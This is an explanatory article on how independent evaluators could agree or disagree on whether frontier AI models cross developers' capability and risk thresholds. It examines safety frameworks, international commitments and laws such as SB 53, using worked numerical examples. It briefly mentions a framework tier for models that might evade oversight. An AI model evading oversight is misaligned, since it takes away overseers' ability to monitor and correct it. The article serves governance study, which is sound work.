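# Agreement Between Independent Evaluators on AI Risk Thresholds

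## What a threshold determination is and why evaluators should reach the same one

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish descriptions of capability or risk, called thresholds, and promise stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches one. A threshold determination is the verdict on whether a given model has reached a threshold, which can be yes, no or undecided. The company that built the model usually gives the verdict. Others who examine the same model may disagree because they interpret the wording differently, saw different evidence, got different test results by chance, or tolerate a different amount of risk. Since 2023, governments and researchers have asked for thresholds specific enough that independent evaluators with the same access would reach the same verdict.

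### Models, frameworks and thresholds

The models in question are "frontier" models, a term with no single cutoff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, uses it for general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also uses a twelve-month limit but applies the term only to models, not to the larger systems that companies build around them.

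A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets its thresholds and commits to a response when a model crosses one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. Most developers wrote their frameworks voluntarily, though laws such as California's SB 53 have begun to require them.

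A capability threshold is something a model can do or help someone do, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is an amount of expected harm or a probability of harm, such as the limit aviation regulators set on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Both examples come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which also covers compute thresholds, set by the amount of computation used in training. Compute is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger, and the Forum would use it at most as a first filter.

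Risk thresholds are closest to what people actually worry about, and they are also the hardest to apply. Some arithmetic shows why. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from one type of cyberattack as

expected harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

and count as the AI's contribution the difference between this figure with the AI and without it. For the damage that cybercrime already does worldwide they start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose that a risk threshold stood at $10 billion of added harm a year, and that two evaluators agreed that a model would raise the damage by 2 percent. An evaluator who took the bottom of the interval would get $2 billion and answer "not crossed". One who took the top would get $20 billion and answer "crossed".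 They have no quarrel about the model at all.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, but advise companies not to base decisions directly on them because reliable risk estimates are lacking. They recommend that a company first set a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The Forum found that capability thresholds are also the most common kind in practice, and it listed how to determine that a model has crossed one as an open question.

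### From test result to consequence

In September 2026, for example, the developer Anthropic released a model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. After testing, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. Based on this judgement, it made Fable 5.1 generally available with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor and limited Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company repeated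 this arrangement for the next version in November.

Deciding whether the model had crossed CB-2 required judgement. No test score by itself shows that a model can replace a rare expert, so a person must decide which scores would count as showing it, and a second person might decide differently. If the verdict had been "crossed", Anthropic would have had to justify its safeguards against a more serious threat.

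Developers usually evaluate their own models, often against thresholds they wrote themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to two of the company's own thresholds, for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such updates are legitimate, since the science changes and official guidance recommends them, but they mean one company set the thresholds, revised them and judged its own models against them.

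METR (2026), an outside group, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, with API access to the model and some information that Anthropic chose to supply. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could then review and edit it before METR signed off. METR also directs readers to a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

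Anthropic wrote that METR's external testing of the earlier model, Mythos 5.1, was consistent with the company's own assessment. This agreement has some value, but it is weak evidence that the threshold itself is clear unless both parties saw the same material and reached their verdicts independently. The terms of the Mythos 5.2 evaluation show how far an ordinary outside evaluation can fall short of those conditions.

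Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent its first year on systems that it expected to match or surpass the best available. It chose them partly by the amount of computation used in training, a method it called imperfect. The auditors that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes would be another type of evaluator.

### The requirement

The requirement is that two or more evaluators reach the same verdict on the same threshold without conferring, given the same model version, permissions, documents, compute budget and time. Evaluators with different access may disagree only because they saw different things, and those who confer may agree only because one deferred to another.

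An early official version of this standard appears in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published a few days before the first AI Safety Summit. The document advised developers to tie each threshold to concrete test results, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met it. Its term "risk thresholds" covers any risk assessment result that triggers action, so the advice applies to capability thresholds too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) repeated the advice but replaced "information" with "resources". The change is useful because two evaluators can have the same documents but very different computing budgets and staff.

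The clearest statement comes from four authors at the security firm Pattern Labs. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, hold that a capability threshold must have three properties:

1. It is reasonably convenient to measure. If the threshold is "high-school level", at least an expert should be able to tell what that level is.
2. It corresponds strongly to the threat. There should be a reason to think that a model at this level makes the feared event more likely.
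3. It is reasonably easy to resolve. Experts who look at the results should reach consensus on whether the model exceeds it.

They call the last of these crucial. People will argue about where a threshold belongs, and Gekker and colleagues want them to do so while designing the evaluation, because arguing then does far less damage than disputing a finished result.

Their worked example shows how a threshold acquires these properties. An official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and fears that software developers at power plants and similar sites, who have no training in cybersecurity, could use it to attack their employers. The evaluation doesn't need to test general programming skill, because these people already have it, or scouting the target from outside, because they work there. They lack the skill of lateral movement, which means getting from one machine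 to more important machines on the same network. One possible threshold is that the system can produce malicious code that moves through the network from the inside and, with high probability, evades standard security products. Two experts could settle whether a system meets this threshold far more easily than whether it has "dangerous cyber capability", although they would still need a number for "high probability" and a list of products for "standard".

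The paper is advice from practitioners, who leave experimental validation of their guidelines to future work. Consensus is also a weaker requirement than agreement between experts who are asked separately. Experts can reach consensus by talking until the doubtful ones give way, and their final verdict is then weak evidence of how clear the threshold was.

### Why the same verdict matters

The simplest reason evaluators should reach the same determination is that outsiders can then check what a developer claims. The statement that a model has not crossed a threshold is a factual claim, and only someone able to apply the threshold can check it. Anterola and colleagues observe that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which leaves third parties unable to verify the determination even when the threshold is public.

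Comparing companies also depends on agreement among evaluators. OpenAI defines its "High" threshold for cyber risk by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's requires added expected harm at severe scale. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross the first without crossing the second. Agreement among evaluators would not make the two thresholds equivalent, but it would fix what each verdict means, so a reader could see which company had set the lower bar. They argue, plausibly, that without such agreement a company can adopt a weak trigger, claim commitments much like its competitors', and put pressure on them to match its weak trigger.

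The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also have a conflict of interest, because they work for the developer and a finding that it has can mean months of delay or expensive safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's rules require providers to define their criteria beforehand, so they cannot adjust their tolerance for risk when a release is near. That is true only to the extent that the criteria have a fixed meaning. If evaluators can interpret "significant" help to a weapon-maker differently in June than they did in March, a developer can adjust its tolerance without changing the text, perhaps without noticing.

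Developers can benefit too. The first reason the UK officials gave was that specific observations let a company plan its response in advance and act immediately when the situation arises. For example, a company that knows which result will require it to tighten security can start the work before the result comes in. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve developers, reports that vague commitments make company decisions hard to predict, at least for outsiders. The median framework scored about 18 percent, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54 percent.

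Lastly, a promise is weak if nobody can show that it has been broken. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, and then releases one without them. To show a breach, a critic must first establish that the model was above the threshold. If competent evaluators could honestly differ on that, the developer can always dispute the breach. The study of twelve frameworks also found that vagueness makes it hard both to predict what companies will do and to determine whether they have kept past commitments.

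When only the developer can apply a threshold, its staff may still apply it quite consistently, because they share habits and memories of earlier cases that outsiders lack. The developer can still plan ahead, but the other benefits are lost. Outsiders cannot check the verdict, so they cannot show a breach. They can compare two companies only by comparing their announcements. The developer, which has an interest in the result, keeps as much discretion as before, because no one is in a position to say that it misapplied the threshold. The think tank IAPS was responding to this kind of weakness when it compared Anthropic's original policy with the UK guidance and made verifiable risk thresholds its top recommendation.

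### Agreement and validity

Agreement is how often evaluators who judge the same case independently give the same verdict. A threshold is valid to the extent that crossing it corresponds to the danger it is meant to mark. Evaluators can agree on whether a threshold has been crossed even if the threshold is not valid.

Evaluators can agree and all be wrong, as in this invented case based on a difficulty that Gekker and colleagues describe. A developer worries that its model could discover unknown security flaws in software, so it sets a threshold that the model crosses if it finds the flaw in at least eight of ten test programs. Two evaluators run the test separately, and each counts nine and reports "crossed". But the ten programs and their solutions were on the public internet, and the model had been trained on them. On ten new programs it would have found only one flaw. Both evaluators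 are therefore wrong, and more evaluators running the same test would have made the same mistake.

The opposite error is just as possible. If both evaluators put little effort into elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do, both may report "not crossed" for a model that a determined attacker could push well past the threshold. Gekker and colleagues write that a missed capability may lead to a dangerous release, while an overly strict evaluation restricts a useful model and can erode trust in later warnings.

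In their list, correspondence to the threat is the requirement for validity and ease of resolution is the requirement for agreement, and a designer can easily improve one by weakening the other. Evaluators can easily agree on a count of solved test programs precisely because it leaves out most of what makes an attacker dangerous. In 2023, the UK officials doubted that anyone could yet define a set of testable observations that would detect every identified risk reliably enough, so they allowed developers to weigh wider evidence too, such as expert forecasts and unexpected findings from open-ended testing. Such evidence probably improves validity, but two evaluators may weigh it differently.

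### The Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice

Neither of the two main international texts on thresholds contains the requirement in full. The older is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary pledge. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made it in May 2024, and more joined later. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give specific examples of situations that would pose such risks. They also promised to assess whether a model had breached a threshold and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the threshold.

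The commitments do not use the word "measurable". The closest wording is in the last sentence: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This does not specify who should be able to make the assessment. The companies assess the thresholds themselves, and need to consider results from independent evaluators or governments only "as appropriate". A threshold that only the company that wrote it could apply would arguably satisfy this text.

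At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD website's account of discussions at the February 2025 follow-up summit in France, still lists as open questions which evaluation method to use for each type of threshold and how to make thresholds harder to game.

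The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is stricter. Independent experts completed it in July 2025, and its safety and security chapter applies to the providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that a provider can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

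The Code's term for a threshold is a "systemic risk tier". Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may also use other metrics such as risk estimates. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin to allow for problems such as weak elicitation. Tiers are compulsory for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, signatories may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, and the Code does not explicitly require those criteria to be measurable.

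The word's effect is uncertain because the Code's glossary doesn't define it. Measure 3.4 allows qualitative risk estimates, such as a score of "moderate" or "critical", so a tier that includes a risk estimate could depend partly on a label that two evaluators would assign differently.

The Code is more exact about the tests used to assign tiers. Evaluations must be reproducible, which the glossary defines as giving consistent results from the same data, code, techniques and conditions. The Code mentions reporting inter-annotator agreement, or how often people who label the same outputs give the same label, as one way to guard against bias in human grading. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or an early search finds nobody suitable. These evaluators test the model, but the signatory decides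 whether the risk is acceptable and then reports whether and how their work informed its decision. The Code therefore comes close to requiring that a second team could obtain the same score, but it doesn't require that the team would use that score to place the model in the same tier.

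## Find the words that evaluators can read differently

The first step is to mark the words in the threshold that competent, honest evaluators could interpret differently, because a test score alone doesn't determine the verdict.

### How to mark up a threshold

1. List the kinds of harm that the framework covers, and note any that have no threshold.
2. Copy out each threshold together with its footnotes and definitions, and record the version. Companies often put a decisive detail in a footnote.
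3. Split the threshold into conditions that can each be true or false, and write down whether "and" or "or" connects them.
4. Mark every word that an evaluator must interpret before answering yes or no. Most of these words concern the degree of help, the person helped, the baseline for comparison, the duration, the thing under test or the cause of an effect. Also note how sure the evaluator has to be, which many thresholds leave out.
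5. For each marked word, write down two readings that an evaluator could defend from the text alone.
6. Describe a model, real or invented, that crosses the threshold on one reading but not on the other. If nobody can think of one, leave the word alone.

Almost any word is vague in some cases, but searching for a dividing case limits the list to words that could change a verdict. Evaluators need to repeat the search as models improve. When every model was far too weak to help a weapon-maker, nobody had to decide what "significantly" meant, because every reading led to the same verdict, "not crossed".

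### The thresholds in force in late 2026

Anthropic's current thresholds are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its cyber threshold in August 2026. The table condenses the three texts. Its OpenAI entries draw on the cyber wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce and on the biology and AI research wording in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the blog AI Lab Watch.

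| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | None | High: removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Critical: produces working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
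| Biology and chemistry | Lower: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Upper: can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed for new weapons | High: gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale"; a lower level covers "significant but not severe harm" |
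| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Has sped up AI progress "substantially" from historical rates, or could fully automate any Google team that works on AI capabilities |

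Anthropic has changed its wording most. Until February 2026 its policy described a worrying level of cyber capability but left the exact threshold undecided. Version 3.0 then dropped the category, as Anterola and colleagues note. Between April and July the company revised its upper biology threshold once and twice revised its AI research threshold, which it said "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind kept its cyber sentence from September 2025 word for word, but added a lower tier for biology and for models that might evade oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the blog Frontier Risk, calls the new version an improvement that still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

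The companies partly concede the point. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say much in advance about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI promises measurable thresholds, but the AI Lab Watch commentary notes that the framework gives no details of the capability tests.

Anthropic has a serious argument for leaving the tests out. In October 2024 it stopped naming them in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. But this flexibility makes it harder for evaluators to agree. Anthropic acknowledges that one organisation's idea of a good risk assessment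 "may be very different from another's", and would like third parties to eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

### Degree, actor and baseline

Words of degree are the easiest to find. Suppose 6 in 100 people with basic technical training complete a weapon-related laboratory task without a model, and 12 in 100 complete it with one. One evaluator concludes that the model can "significantly help", because it doubled the number who succeed. Another concludes that it can't, because 88 in 100 still fail, compared with 94 without the model. Testing more people would make the two percentages more certain, but it wouldn't settle which evaluator is right. Evaluators could disagree in the same way about OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance.

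Anthropic has had this difficulty with its own models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model from earlier in 2026, it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower biology threshold, and that a literal reading of the upper one would cover many models. Two evaluators will disagree about all of those models if one follows the upper threshold's literal wording and the other follows its evident purpose.

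In May 2026 Anthropic revised the upper threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". Footnotes in the version now in force address several ambiguities. A "well-resourced team" has, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. The "small number" of specialists whom the model would replace means, for example, hundreds. The weapons must be capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19. But "functionally substitute" can still be read in two ways. An evaluator could require that a team with the model succeeds about as often as a team with the specialist, or only that the team with the model can succeed at all. If the team has a one-in-five chance of success with the model and would have a four-in-five chance with the specialist, the model crosses the threshold only under the second reading.

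The revision also changed which dangers the threshold covers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the loss of scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries that the threshold now excludes other routes to a new weapon. An evaluator could share that worry and still agree with Anthropic about what the new text means.

Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is ambiguous in its grammar. It can mean that the added harm must itself be severe, or that the model must add some expected harm from attacks that are severe. Suppose that a model raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. The added expected harm is

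0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million a year.

If "severe" means at least $1 billion, the model does not cross the threshold on the first reading. It does on the second, because a $100 billion attack is severe and the model has made such an attack more likely.

Evaluators can just as easily read words for people differently. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic technical background. A software engineer fits Anthropic's description but may not have a background relevant to biology. If one evaluator recruits biology graduates for a trial and another recruits software engineers, the biology graduates may already know what the engineers would have to learn from the model. The measured uplift could then differ widely, even though each evaluator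 could defend its choice of participants. Google DeepMind ranks actors by resources instead of education, so evaluators would have to translate either trial's result into those terms before comparing it with the company's threshold.

The baseline can matter more than either of these, because uplift is the success rate with the new model minus the success rate with a baseline that the evaluator must choose. Suppose that 5 percent of a test group succeed with the tools of 2021, 20 percent with the best AI models of 2023, 35 percent with a rival's model that anyone can already use, and 38 percent with the new model. The uplift is 33, 18 or 3 percentage points, depending on the baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold specifies a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI for all its misuse thresholds, and Anthropic suggests the models of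 2023 for its upper biology threshold. Anthropic's policy gives no baseline for its lower biology threshold, so an evaluator could defend any of the three figures.

Comparison with rival models appears elsewhere in the frameworks. After determining whether a model crosses a threshold, Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. An evaluator who made that comparison during the threshold determination would find that a dangerous model crosses no threshold if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one.

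Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's cyber thresholds as having no stated counterfactual, meaning no description of the world without the model. The High threshold does mention "existing" bottlenecks, but "existing" could refer to when the company wrote the threshold or when it tests the model. If other AI tools removed a bottleneck between those dates, a new model that can also remove it crosses the threshold under the first reading but not the second.

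### What the evaluator judges, and over what period

People usually use a model as part of a system, which may include tools such as a code debugger and safeguards that block dangerous requests. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels "absent mitigation measures", so a refusal by the finished product does not show that the model is below them. Anthropic writes of "AI systems with the ability" to help. Most evaluators would probably test such a system with its safeguards off, but one who tested the public product could cite the word "systems" in support.

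The Critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework has two branches. The branch on exploits for unknown flaws applies to a "tool-augmented model", while the branch on new attack strategies mentions only "the model". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) restates the whole threshold for "a model" and leaves out "tool-augmented". OpenAI may have meant only to shorten the sentence. Still, a model that can write a working exploit only with a debugger crosses the threshold under the framework's wording, but might not under a strict reading of the restatement.

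An AI research threshold may be applied to a whole company rather than a single model. On November 9, 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model had not met its AI research threshold. A day later, in a filing for its planned share offering, the company stated that it *had* met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy permits both kinds of verdict, since one route to the threshold concerns what Anthropic's models could do in place of its staff and the other concerns the pace of AI progress. Two evaluators asked whether "Anthropic's threshold" has been crossed could therefore give opposite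 answers without disagreeing, if one judged the model and the other judged the company.

Under Google DeepMind's version, a model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with a substantial effect on progress. Read literally, this excludes a model that just finished training, however capable, because nobody has used it yet, but an evaluator who considers the threshold's purpose would count the model if it clearly could have that effect. The company also expects acceleration to come more from models built into workflows than from a model alone, which makes it even harder to decide whether any one model has reached the level.

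Evaluators could disagree about how long a period to measure. Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the fastest "extended" progress it saw before AI contributed much to research, and defines "extended" as at least three model generations. It released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Three generations could fit into half a year if each such release counts as one, or take several years if only larger steps count. The pace of progress varies more over short periods, so the fastest short period in the past will usually look faster than the fastest long one. An evaluator who counts every release would therefore tend to set a higher bar for doubling.

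OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement includes a speed-up that lasts for "several months". One evaluator could reasonably take that to mean three months and another six, and they would then disagree about a speed-up that has lasted four. A smaller problem of this kind has already occurred. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic reported that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended. On the policy's updates page, Anthropic (2026) describes the old definition of that interval as ambiguous. The company clarified the definition and extended the interval to six months.

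### Conditions and causes

The logical structure of a long threshold is often unclear. OpenAI's High cyber threshold requires a model to remove existing bottlenecks, "including by" automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets "OR" automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Suppose a model finds and exploits vulnerabilities automatically, but attackers still lack enough people to run the operations that follow. One evaluator might conclude that the model crosses the threshold because it does one of the two things listed, while another might conclude that it doesn't because the main clause requires it to remove the bottleneck, which is still there. The word "including" also allows for ways of crossing the threshold that OpenAI hasn't listed.

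Anthropic's AI research threshold is easier to examine if its parts are set out like this:

```
crossed if
  SUBSTITUTION
  or (DOUBLING and CAUSE and TREND)
```

SUBSTITUTION means models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. DOUBLING means the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the baseline pace. CAUSE means automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. TREND means even greater acceleration seems likely if progress continues this way.

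TREND follows the words "such that" in the policy, so a reader could take it as a comment on the other two conditions rather than a separate test. Cotra's summary of the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) has two numbered conditions, which correspond to DOUBLING and CAUSE. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.4 suggests that the company regards TREND as a real requirement. Anthropic considered a case in which progress was steady or slowing but still far faster than it would have been without AI. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because there might be good reason to expect the trend to continue instead of accelerating.

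That case also shows that "acceleration" can mean two things. Anthropic measures progress by how many times "effective" scale multiplies, where effective scale combines more computation with better algorithms. Suppose effective scale used to grow 9-fold each year, would now grow only 3-fold without AI tools, and still grows 9-fold with them. Two years of 3-fold growth add up to 9-fold growth, so the tools have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but the pace is the same as in the past. The current text requires progress to be double *both* the expected pace without AI and the fastest pace seen before AI contributed much, so the threshold is not crossed in this example.

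Before April 2026, even "doubling" was unclear in Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 described AI that would compress two years of progress into one. According to Anthropic, readers could have taken this to mean twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 made clear that it meant the rate of progress. The policy now includes an example in which the baseline is a factor of 9 in a year, so double the rate is a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

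The two readings are far apart. Cotra estimates that for AI to double the overall pace of progress through better software alone, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Under a simple model in which researchers' labour and the computation for their experiments matter about equally, the labour would have to become four to nine times as productive, because its effect grows only with its square root. She puts the figure today at perhaps ten times, since the easier discoveries have already been made, and calls the estimate very uncertain. If she is roughly right, an evaluator who took "doubling" to mean productivity could have answered "crossed" when researchers were twice as productive, well before the company reached the point it meant.

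CAUSE remains difficult to judge. Suppose that progress has doubled and that AI tools account for 40 percent of the increase, with the rest due to more staff and computation. An evaluator who takes "substantially attributable" to mean a large share would count this, while one who takes it to mean most of the increase would not. Evaluators can also differ on when AI has to be the cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it also thought that its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster pace going. An evaluator who accepts both findings will answer "mostly not AI" if asked what started the acceleration, but may well answer "AI" if asked what sustains it.

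### How sure the evaluator must be

Evaluators who agree on every word so far can still differ about how much evidence a verdict needs. The AI research threshold contains several standards. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, it must be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause, and further acceleration must seem "likely". The policy doesn't specify how confident an expectation has to be. One evaluator might wait until the faster pace appears in test results, while another might accept a forecast, as Anthropic did in November. Forecasts have an advantage because, as Zinner points out, by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research that produced it has already happened. But forecasts are harder to check, and much of the forecasting evidence in this case is confidential.

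The dispute over Anthropic's July 2026 models shows how much the standard matters. In its August report, the company judged that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR examined the private version of the report and other confidential data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and said that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

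The two groups therefore had similar beliefs. METR would have judged the threshold "crossed" under a rule that only requires crossing to be plausible. If the rule instead required crossing to be more likely than not, most of the researchers at both METR and Anthropic would have answered "not crossed".

A clearer definition of "doubling" might have reduced the uncertainty but could not have removed it, because some of it came from the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

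Cotra also reached a different verdict, but on a different case. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. From the public version, she concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed", because progress at Anthropic between October 2025 and October 2026 had been about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months, and automation was probably the main reason it was still so fast. METR's "plausible" concerned the models of mid-July, and METR had seen far more evidence. Since the two verdicts concern different dates and rest on different evidence, comparing them reveals little about how clear the threshold is.

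An evaluator can also reject an argument without rejecting its conclusion. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, METR held that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR could have made this finding about the quality of the case while believing that the risk was low. If a threshold doesn't specify who has to prove what, one evaluator may record an inadequate case as "crossed", another may record it as "undecided", and a third may set the company's argument aside and give a personal best guess.

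That same month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's threshold is about what a model *can* do, so one evaluator might answer "not crossed" until someone demonstrates the capability, while another might answer "undecided" until someone rules it out. OpenAI chose to tighten its controls while the question was open, but another evaluator could accept all of its test results and still decline to call the model Critical.

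### When there is no threshold

Marking up words cannot explain every difference between verdicts. In April 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-5.5 had reached its High threshold for cyber capability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, was better at hacking but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic had removed cyber from its list of thresholds two months earlier.

Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, so two evaluators could agree completely about what Mythos Preview could do and both correctly report that it had crossed none. The difference between Anthropic's verdict and OpenAI's can therefore be explained without assuming that Anthropic read a vague term more leniently or tested its model less thoroughly. Clearer wording wouldn't resolve the difference, because Anthropic would first have to decide that cyberattacks belong in its framework. Mowshowitz finds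 the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice a company has to deal with them.

A framework can also cover a domain but lack a level that another framework has. Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm, but that OpenAI's Critical threshold has no equivalent at either of the other companies. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. An evaluator of a Google DeepMind model with the same abilities could not have given a corresponding verdict.

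### Vague wording under SB 53

These gaps have legal consequences in California. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. Anterola and colleagues summarise the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These numbers describe the harm, but the developer writes the capability threshold that is meant to give warning of it.

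A penalty therefore depends on what the developer's own words required. A company might promise extra safeguards for any model that gives "significant" help to a weapon-maker. If it then released a model without those safeguards, and the model doubled a novice's chance of success from 6 to 12 percent, the company could reply that it never considered the increase significant. The state would have to show that the company's reading was wrong, not just that another reading was also reasonable. A court might interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but a regulator could not rely on that.

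Such a law can also give developers a reason to use vague wording. If a developer promises safeguards once a model solves eight of ten named test problems, the state can easily prove a breach. A breach is harder to prove if a competitor promises them for "significant" capability, although the two may be equally cautious in practice. This matters beyond California because other laws also build on company frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act alongside SB 53.

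Which document a critic cites also matters, because Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A departure from its Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore not automatically a breach of the document that counts under the law. Under the policy, an Anthropic employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company has met the policy's main procedural commitments, but does not review the substance of its decisions.

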